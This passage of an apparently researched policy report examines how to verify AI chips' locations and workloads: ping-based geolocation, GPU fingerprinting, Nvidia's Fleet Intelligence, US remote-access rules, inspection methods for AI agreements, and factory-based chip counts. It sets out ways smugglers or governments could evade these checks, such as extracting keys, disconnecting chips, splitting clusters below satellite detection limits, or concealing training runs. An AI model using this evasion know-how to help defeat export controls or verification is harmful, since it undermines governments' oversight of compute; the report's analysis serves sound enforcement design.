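The timing locates the device that holds the key, which might not be the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copied it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, the computer could sign each challenge within a millisecond, and the server would record the chip as being in Singapore. Without the key, the computer could only forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, and the delay would reveal that the chip was elsewhere.

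The key must also be part of the chip itself. If the designer stored it in a separate security component on the server's circuit board, a smuggler could ship the chips to China and leave the component behind, where it would still respond to location checks.

The harm from one stolen key depends on the design. If every chip has its own key and extracting one takes weeks of laboratory work, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to do that work 10,000 times. A software flaw that exposed the keys of an entire chip model would be far worse, because one discovery would defeat the check on every chip of that model. The designer could issue a fix, but smugglers would have no reason to install it. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would estimate the cost of defeating possible improvements at scale, which is more useful than knowing whether someone can break a single chip.

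#### Recognising a chip by its quirks

GPU fingerprinting might provide a second way to identify a chip. Small variations in manufacturing make some parts of a chip slightly faster than others, and the pattern differs even between chips of the same model. A program that times these parts can use the pattern to tell one chip from another.

In *DRAWN APART*, a study of how websites could track their visitors, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed that this works on ordinary computers. They ran short drawing tasks in a web browser and measured differences in speed between parts of the graphics processor. The method distinguished devices that earlier techniques could not tell apart. In a test on more than 2,500 devices belonging to volunteers, adding it to an existing tracking method increased the median time the researchers could track a device by up to 67%.

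For export control, the designer would record each chip's pattern before shipping and compare it with later measurements. A computer using a stolen key would then also have to imitate the pattern. Identifying chips this way is harder than tracking website visitors, who were not trying to fool the test, because a smuggler who controls the whole machine could record a chip's timings and play them back. The pattern may also drift with temperature and age. Fingerprinting alone does not show where a chip is, so it would have to be part of the timed exchange.

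### Georgetown's comparison of methods

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner. The researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. They divided geolocation into satellite positioning such as GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

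They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. An owner might cheat some of them by placing a transmitter near the server to imitate GPS signals, or by sending the traffic of a chip in China through a network in Malaysia.

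The team recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. The bill's list is looser because it also includes attestations, which are not among the study's five categories.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. One likely reason is that repeating a ping costs almost nothing once the software and servers exist, while repeating an inspection costs about as much as the first visit. A ping system can also check every connected chip, while inspectors normally see only a sample.

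The result had no exceptions in 10 million scenarios, but all the scenarios came from the same model. If the model left out a way of defeating pings, running it more often would not reveal the omission.

#### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. The researchers think no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter, and they do not expect any enforcement method to stop smuggling completely.

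Accuracy is another limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. By the arithmetic above, 32 kilometres corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay in a router matters. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to confirm the street address in a declaration or to detect that a company has moved its servers to another warehouse across town.

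### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the trusted server, which is simpler than stealing a key. Chips can run in a network with no outside connection, or behind a firewall that blocks the challenge. The server then gets no response, and its operators can't tell why.

Compliant chips also sometimes fail to reply. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips and disconnected them from the network. In a given week, 3% of the other 99,000 are in storage, under repair or badly connected. The server gets no reply from 1,000 diverted chips and 2,970 compliant ones, so only about a quarter of the chips that fail to reply have been diverted.

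Investigators could narrow these down before visiting anyone, because repairs usually affect a few chips for a few weeks, while diversion tends to remove whole racks for good. Each chip's last valid reply would also give them a date and an approximate place to start from. If someone stores these replies, they would partly make up for the lack of anything like a satellite archive for chips.

Owners have to face consequences when a chip doesn't respond to location checks, or smugglers will keep their chips offline. The bill allows the final rule to require companies to notify BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to fix the problem. But the bill sets no penalty for a chip's failure to respond in itself. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch,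 so a disconnected chip in China would probably keep working.

### Nvidia's own location software

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An earlier report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a monitoring programme that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners.

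The software combines data that the servers report about themselves with measurements of communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay is stronger evidence because a dishonest owner who controls a server may be able to falsify what it reports, but cannot reduce the time a signal needs to travel the cable.

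Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler could pose as another kind of customer, such as a university or a manufacturer with its own servers. Since customers install the software themselves, Nvidia will detect a missing chip only if it compares the chips that report with a complete list of those sold.

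Still, the announcement makes it harder to argue that location checks cannot work. MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a summary by Newsroom America. The industry was opposing the bill at the time, but a company can oppose a rule it thinks is feasible. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China, Faisal reported.

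### Objections from industry

The first complaint is about cost. Someone has to write the firmware, run the trusted servers and investigate every chip that doesn't respond. Nvidia is willing to give its software away, which suggests that the market leader can afford the technical part. A smaller chip designer would have to spread similar development costs over far fewer chips, and every seller would have to pay for investigating unresponsive chips. The bill requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it recommends a mechanism, and lets it consider them in the rule.

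The more serious commercial problem may be that foreign customers won't trust equipment that reports to an American company or, indirectly, to the American government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Buyers in other countries could have similar worries and turn to Chinese chips.

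Defenders of the bill can answer that a ping need not reveal anything private. The server sends a random number and receives a signature, and neither contains information about the customer's data or models. But a customer cannot easily confirm that the firmware does only this. Publishing the code and letting outside experts examine it would help more than a promise from the seller.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also warned in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building remote controls into chips would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' or banks' computers. It is weaker against a location check, which does not need the power to turn anything off. But any added firmware may contain flaws, and the bill requires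 Commerce to give priority to reducing that risk when it considers improvements.

The bill may give exporters something in return, because Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on where chips with these mechanisms may go. If the rules were relaxed, Nvidia might gain customers in countries where licences are now hard to get. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill mainly for its security benefit, arguing that China has repeatedly obtained smuggled American chips and used them to power its companies' AI models.

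### Critics who want stricter rules

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random or short-notice ones like those used in nuclear inspection. Inspections are also only one option, so Commerce could choose not to require them.

These are fair readings of the text. But as Rehman accepts, "periodic" does not have to mean at regular intervals, and Commerce could write surprise visits into the final rule. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "at random or on short notice".

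Rehman also objects that the deadlines are too long, and longer than those in the bill's first version of May 2025. On the schedule above, chips could be exported without any new mechanism until the end of 2027. At recent export rates, that might be hundreds of thousands of chips, and the bill does not clearly require owners to add a mechanism to an exported chip that stays where it is. The deadlines are upper limits, however, and Nvidia's programme shows that companies can start sooner. Some delay also has a purpose, because a rushed design with one exploitable flaw could be worse than no mechanism if officials relied on it.

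Attestations seem to be a larger weakness than either. Verification would rely partly on the honesty of American companies, despite the allegations against Super Micro's co-founder. The requirement that the company keep control of the chips reduces this risk. Requiring pings or sample audits alongside each attestation would reduce it further at little extra cost.

### Laboratory tests of where timber grew

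Timber inspectors can test a declaration of origin without the seller's help. A tree takes up rainwater, and the ratio of heavy to light forms (isotopes) of oxygen and hydrogen in rain varies with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. The tree also absorbs traces of metals and other elements from the soil. A laboratory can measure the isotope ratios and trace elements in a piece of wood and compare them with those in samples from known forests.

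*A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion* (Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on timber from eastern Europe. Western sanctions had given traders a reason to relabel Russian and Belarusian wood as coming from elsewhere. The paper combined isotope and trace-element measurements in a statistical model that estimates how wood chemistry varies across the region. The model placed samples within 180 to 230 kilometres of where the trees had grown, and detected 40% to 60% of false claims of origin.

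So the test missed about half of the false claims. Testing more pieces from a suspicious shipment would help. If each test had a 50% chance of detecting a false claim and the errors were unrelated, five tests would detect it 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because trees from the same forest have similar chemistry, and a forest in Belarus may closely resemble one just across the border in Poland.

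On accuracy alone, the ping looks better than laboratory testing of wood. It is accurate to about 32 kilometres at best, and a fast reply puts a physical limit on how far away the chip can be, rather than giving a statistical estimate. Repeating a ping also takes almost no resources, while a laboratory needs a piece of the wood and a large collection of reference samples.

But a ping measures only where a chip is at that moment, whereas the chemistry of a plank shows where the tree grew, even after the plank has passed through several traders and countries with forged papers. Chemical testing would expose a seller who declared a legal forest but shipped wood from a distant illegal one, which a satellite image of the declared forest cannot do. An AI chip carries no comparable trace of where it has been, since its silicon is the same in Malaysia as in China.

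The timber test also works without the trader's cooperation, once customs officers have a sample. A ping needs a powered chip, a working connection and an owner who lets the reply out. Owners who comply and keep their chips connected will therefore be the easiest to check, while finding the others will depend on sales records, informants and visits.

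## Rented chips and the problem of verifying use

Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and reportedly rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, Grunewald writes. With remote access, the customer sends its programs and data over a network, the rented chips run the programs, and the customer downloads the results. Because no chip crosses a border, location checks could have found all of Megaspeed's servers in the right building while Alibaba was using them from China.

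Rented chips may supply a large part of China's computing. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). That estimate predates the November 2026 US rule restricting such rentals.

### From legal rental to licence requirement

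For years, US export law covered the sale of a server but not the rental of its computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a company in Beijing use servers that needed a licence to be shipped there. Grunewald describes such rentals as generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

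The new rule took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all such rentals.

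Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to share work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the chips between connected buildings.

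The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, it needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable.

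Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Large Chinese companies already expect to lose computing power. Chan reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next AI models, and that Alibaba warned it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

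Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would write remote access into export control law (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). This would make the policy harder for a later administration to withdraw. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*). Providers would be reporting their own paying customers, so the scheme would depend on providers that already want to cooperate.

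### What a cloud provider can learn about its customers

The November rule relies on companies to investigate their customers. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Some buyers inside China have a similar duty. Licence conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require buyers of certain chips to screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

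Banks call this process "know your customer". A provider asks for registration papers, the names of directors and owners, and the intended use, then checks the answers against company registers and sanctions lists. This lets the provider confirm that the customer exists and that the payments come from an account in the customer's name.

Ownership is harder to establish. Megaspeed is registered in Singapore, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. This doesn't make Alibaba the parent company, but a lender with a claim on a borrower's main business can have as much influence as a shareholder without appearing on a list of shareholders.

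A buyer with an American address can also have foreign owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Foreign control can be even harder to detect when ownership is divided. Suppose three funds in different countries each own a third of a cloud company. The share register could list all three accurately without showing that one person in Shenzhen controls them.

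A provider that has identified its customer correctly may still not know who uses the chips. A software company in Singapore could rent 1,000 chips and let a client use 800 of them, while the provider deals only with the software company's account. The rule covers indirect access, and "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot safely ignore obvious signs. But if a customer lies plausibly, a careful provider may meet its legal duty even though a forbidden user is using its chips.

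Even a complete list of users would not show what the chips are doing. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese retailer could rent chips to suggest products to shoppers. If the retailer later began training a language model on the same chips, its name, owners and bank account would stay the same.

### Why a chip's workload is harder to observe than a crop

A soybean crop takes about four months to grow. In that time a Sentinel-2 satellite passes over the field about 24 times, so even if cloud spoils three-quarters of the images, six remain. Farmers cannot turn a pasture into a soy field and back between passes, so the soy traders could map fields once a year and still find farmers who had planted on newly cleared land.

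A data centre can switch from one job to another in seconds without any change to the building, the cooling or the chips' locations. Suppose an operator answers users' requests for 22 hours a day and trains a model for the other two. An inspector who arrived at a random moment would have a one in 12 chance of catching the training. With a few minutes' warning, the operator could stop the training before the inspector arrived.

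Past use is also hard to reconstruct. A cleared field stays visible for years, but an operator can erase a chip's memory as soon as a job ends. The trained model survives as a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips are running and a way to check whether they are accurate.

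### Proposals for checking workloads

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines how governments could confirm that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence of how thousands of chips are used over several months. Both papers assume that a government may be trying to cheat. A cloud provider checking a tenant has an easier task, because it controls the building and the network.

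The last column of this table is based on the two papers' assessments, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | Claim it tests | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload records | The declared jobs account for the chips' time | The owner's logs | Needs other methods to test the logs |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The recorded jobs took place as described | Code, data and models for those jobs, and a computer both sides trust | Trusted computers and tests for faked data still needed |
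| Network taps | Traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | Devices on the data centre's cables | Could work with existing chips, but devices and analysis need development |
| Power and other sensors | The total amount of computing fits the records | Meters inside the data centre | Could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Limits on network speed | Groups of chips cannot combine for a large training run | Physical access to the equipment, but not to code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
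| Security features in chips | The chips ran the programs they report | Chips that both sides trust | Some features are common, but not yet secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any claim that staff know about | Safe contact with staff | Could start soonest, but effectiveness is uncertain |

#### Records and repeated jobs

Scher and Thiergart call the first method "compute accounting". The owner keeps a register of what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors test the entries, add up the hours and work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation. An EU importer does something similar when it compares a farm's declared harvest with what the land could yield.

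To test an entry, inspectors repeat the job on a computer that both sides trust. If the owner recorded a set of questions, the model used and its answers, running the same model on those questions should produce the same answers. For a training job, inspectors could repeat only the short stretch between two saved copies of the model and compare the result with the second copy.

Even honest records may not match exactly, though. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions slightly affects the rounding. The same question can produce a slightly different answer when the chips are handling other requests at the same time. A strict comparison would therefore raise false alarms, but loosening it would make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to control this variation, but they list detecting code and data designed to fool a repeat test as an unsolved problem.

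#### Network traffic and power

Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates. A network tap intercepts this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the job the chips' owner declared. The strongest versions would require new hardware near the chips, and researchers still need a reliable way to show from the traffic that the chips ran only that job.

Power meters reveal less about the data and are easier to add. Baker and colleagues would use them with other sensors to estimate how much computing a site did, then compare the estimate with the total in its records. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify a job when a government is trying to disguise it. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could run known jobs and record the power pattern of each.

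Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates needed to train across many groups.

#### Trusted hardware

A chip with secure boot and Confidential Computing could also keep a signed log of the programs it ran. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing isolates a job so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Versions of both already exist. But the inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a government might suspect that a rival's chips contain hidden weaknesses.

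An alternative is to put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around both methods of this kind and security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress.

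#### Whistleblowers and interviews

An operator can alter its logs more easily than it can stop its staff from reporting a secret training run. A large run needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might report it. If each person who knows about the run has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is about 64% with 50 such people. With ten, it is about 18%.

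A government could choose loyal staff or threaten their families, so the real chance that a whistleblower reports a violation could be much lower. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from the state. They also propose interviews, which may expose inconsistent accounts, and intelligence gathering. Intelligence gathering does not need the other country's consent, but it may produce evidence that a third country cannot check.

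### A data centre that declares it only answers requests

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and declares that for 30 days it used them only to answer users' requests. The chips had 7.2 million chip-hours available in that time. Inspectors want to know whether the data centre secretly trained a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

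If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a run of that size takes about 694,000 chip-hours, less than 10% of the month's total. The data centre could therefore use 90% of those monthly chip-hours to answer requests and still train a forbidden model.

The inspectors first check the records, which account for 6.9 million chip-hours. The owner says the chips were idle or under repair for the other 300,000. The forbidden run would need more than twice that many, so one month's gap is not alarming. But after three such months the gap would reach 900,000 chip-hours, which is more than enough for the run. Inspectors would have to add up the unverified hours from month to month or use power readings to confirm that the chips were idle.

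Next, they repeat some of the recorded jobs. If invented entries covered 10% of the chip time, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. They must spread the checks over chip time, because one long false entry can hide more computing than a thousand short ones.

Genuine entries can still overstate the time a job took. If a batch of requests needs nine minutes but the log records ten, inspectors who rerun the requests will get matching answers, even though a tenth of the recorded time could have gone to other work. The inspectors must therefore also measure how long the work should take. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem because it requires estimating how efficiently each job could run.

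Network traffic is another way to test whether rented chips are answering users' questions or training a model. Suppose each chip in a group of 128 produces 2,000 pieces of text a second, at four bytes each. The group's output is about one megabyte a second, so a limit of ten megabytes a second would leave room for users' questions. At that limit, sending one full update of a 100-billion-parameter model, or 200 gigabytes, would take over five and a half hours. Sending 10,000 such updates for a training run would take more than six years.

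Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. It also would not stop one group from training alone. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would still need evidence of what happens inside each group.

| Evidence | Would support the declaration | Would count against it |
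|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Tested records and confirmed idle time cover nearly all of it | Chips were busy for many hours that the records omit |
| Repeated requests | Answers and running times match within a set tolerance | Answers do not match, or jobs run much faster than recorded |
| Network traffic | Modest flows of text to and from users | Large, regular exchanges between groups of chips |
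| Power | Use rises and falls with the number of requests | Use stays high when there are few requests |
| Model parameters | Identical in successive memory snapshots | Small changes again and again |
| Staff | Separate interviews agree | An engineer describes a training project |

The model's parameters are the most direct evidence, because training changes them and answering questions does not. A single change may have an innocent explanation, such as an update to a new version of the model. High power use at night may also be innocent if the data centre has customers in other time zones or saves less urgent work for quiet hours. Either sign would justify more questions, but not a finding that the owner cheated.

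Reinforcement learning makes the declaration much harder to test. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer uses the scores of those attempts to improve the model. Producing the attempts involves the same kind of computing as answering users, and the developer can update the model at another site. The evidence could therefore look much like ordinary service, apart from regular new versions of the model. The inspectors would have to find out whether the requests came from real users.

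### Checking the work without revealing it

Tracing requests to real users would expose private conversations. Repeating a job to check it requires access to the model, and a competitor that obtained the parameters could run the model without paying to train it. Requests to an intelligence or weapons system could also reveal what a government is planning.

Baker and colleagues therefore favour designs in which computers process the secret material and inspectors receive only the result. A confidential repeat test could work like this:

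1. As each job ends, the owner gives the inspectors a hash of its record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record.
2. The inspectors later choose some jobs at random.
3. The owner loads the records, models and data for those jobs into a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and jointly guard.
4. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the jobs and reports only whether they passed.
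5. Both sides watch as someone erases or destroys the storage.

The hashes prevent the owner from rewriting a record after learning which jobs the inspectors chose. The cluster is the hardest part, because each side must be sure the other has not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that rivals both trust "a tall order". Confidential Computing could also let approved test software examine a model without showing it to the inspectors, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

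Simpler methods, such as power meters and limits on network speed, require less secret information and no access to code. Scher and Thiergart point out that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The proposed superintelligence agreement would start this way, giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. However, inspectors who stay in a building may learn about its equipment, staff and customers, which makes some secrets harder to protect.

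Baker and colleagues would reduce the intrusion by monitoring only large-scale computing. They also worry that governments could abuse the monitoring system, particularly if the same hardware could shut chips down, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

A government may still refuse to open a military data centre. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors can already treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a breach. This would work only if the government had agreed to include its military sites.

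Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to resolve. If inspectors learn only that a job failed the test, they cannot tell whether the cause was a rounding difference or a hidden training run. A coffee grower can often answer a false alarm with dated photographs of old coffee trees, which give away nothing valuable. An AI developer might have to reveal part of the model it was trying to protect, and could choose to remain under suspicion instead.

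## Hidden and relocated compute: counting chips from the factory

Audits, pings and workload checks all start from declared chips or buildings. If a company reports four data centres and secretly runs a fifth, inspectors can verify every job in the four without learning about the fifth. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will normally choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If hiding a site is easy, thorough monitoring of declared sites adds little.

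Undeclared clearings are much less of a problem for forest monitors, because Brazil's satellite systems scan the whole Amazon, including unregistered land. Nobody can scan a country for chips this way, because chips are indoors and many of the buildings that could hold them look ordinary from above.

### How much power 50,000 chips need

Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed failed to find about 50,000 chips, although Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Wherever those chips were, the number gives an idea of how much compute someone could hide.

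An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and other computing equipment add to that. One rough allowance is the factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI derives from a newer Nvidia server and applies to other makers' servers:

50,000 × 700 W × 1.74 = 60.9 megawatts

For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works from the data sheet for the whole server, which gives a higher figure here. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the servers:

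50,000 × 1,275 W × 1.14 = 72.7 megawatts

So 50,000 H100s would need roughly 60 to 75 megawatts of IT power. But the chips in question were probably newer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 80% were B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each. That mix would need about 82 megawatts by the first method.

All these figures are below 100 megawatts, the size under which Epoch AI says its survey may miss data centres. Cooling could raise a single site's total demand to 100 megawatts or more, so putting all the chips in one place would risk detection. But the owner could divide them among eight buildings, each with 6,250 chips and about 8 to 10 megawatts of IT power.

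*How to Catch a GPU* examines how the visible signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

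The paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. This estimate rests on one test, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. An owner who disguises a site could hide more computing power than the table suggests, and the paper does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

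Smuggling cases can involve quantities near this limit. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight H100s, together they would need about 9 megawatts.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts is unusual enough to investigate, though the site may turn out to be a Bitcoin mine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests inspecting aluminium smelters too, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre. But a load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out, because the United States has millions of mid-size businesses that typically use that much.

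Dividing the chips among eight buildings requires more landlords, technicians and electricity contracts than keeping them in one, and any of these could lead investigators to the chips. Training one model across several sites is also harder, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could let groups of about 5,000 chips work together on a large run. An owner who only wants to rent the chips to different customers doesn't need to connect the buildings.

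### Starting from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from production instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, whereas millions of farms grow coffee. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory.

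The basic calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips retired or broken

In practice, it could take five steps:

1. The factory reports how many working chips of each model it made. Inspectors compare this with memory deliveries. If a model needs eight stacks of memory, eight million stacks are enough for at most one million chips.
2. The chip designer records each serial number and the first buyer.
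3. Each later seller reports the new owner and address, and inspectors confirm a sample of these through visits or pings.
4. Owners report retired and broken chips, with proof of what happened to them.
5. Investigators look for the remaining chips, starting with the last recorded owner of each.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. The registry would cover new chips, but millions are already in use. For those, the proposed superintelligence agreement would collect the past few years' sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point, according to the proposal.

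Proof matters for broken chips because an owner can easily claim that a missing chip broke, and someone may repair a chip that really did fail. The agreement suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how some chipmakers have had employees watch a production run and then follow the sealed crates to their destination. This is expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to do for millions of chips.

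#### A first attempt at the subtraction

*How to Catch a GPU* makes a rough version of this calculation from Epoch AI's public data. It traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

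The paper treats that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is useful only if the known owners are honest, because tracing a chip to a company does not show which building it is in. A large cloud company, or a government working through one, could keep some of its 15.7 million traced chips at an undeclared site.

#### Errors in the count

The number of unaccounted chips is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of them can have a big effect. Suppose factories made 20 million chips, with an error of 2% either way. Inspectors located 18 million, with an error of 1%, and owners retired or broke one million, with an error of 20%. The three errors are 400,000, 180,000 and 200,000 chips. If they are unrelated, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

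√(400,000² + 180,000² + 200,000²) ≈ 482,000

The estimate is one million unaccounted-for chips, give or take about half a million, which is too imprecise to show whether someone has hidden 50,000.

Serial numbers would make the count much more precise. Investigators would have a list of the missing chips instead of a difference between estimates, and the main errors would be false reports and clerical mistakes. But, as Krawec notes, no international body can demand such a list. The United States could more easily require records from Nvidia than from a Chinese chipmaker.

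Chips made outside the monitored factories would not appear in the count. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, which can be explained without a secret factory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for the most advanced chips infeasible at present, because such plants are too large and complex. But a country may refuse to let inspectors count the output of a known factory, and outsiders would then have to estimate it from the factory's equipment and supplies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tracking the tools and components that chipmaking depends on, which would help with these estimates.

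### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Without a count from the factory, researchers have to estimate smuggling from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of dealers in China and multiplied it by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 140,000 chips for 2024. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

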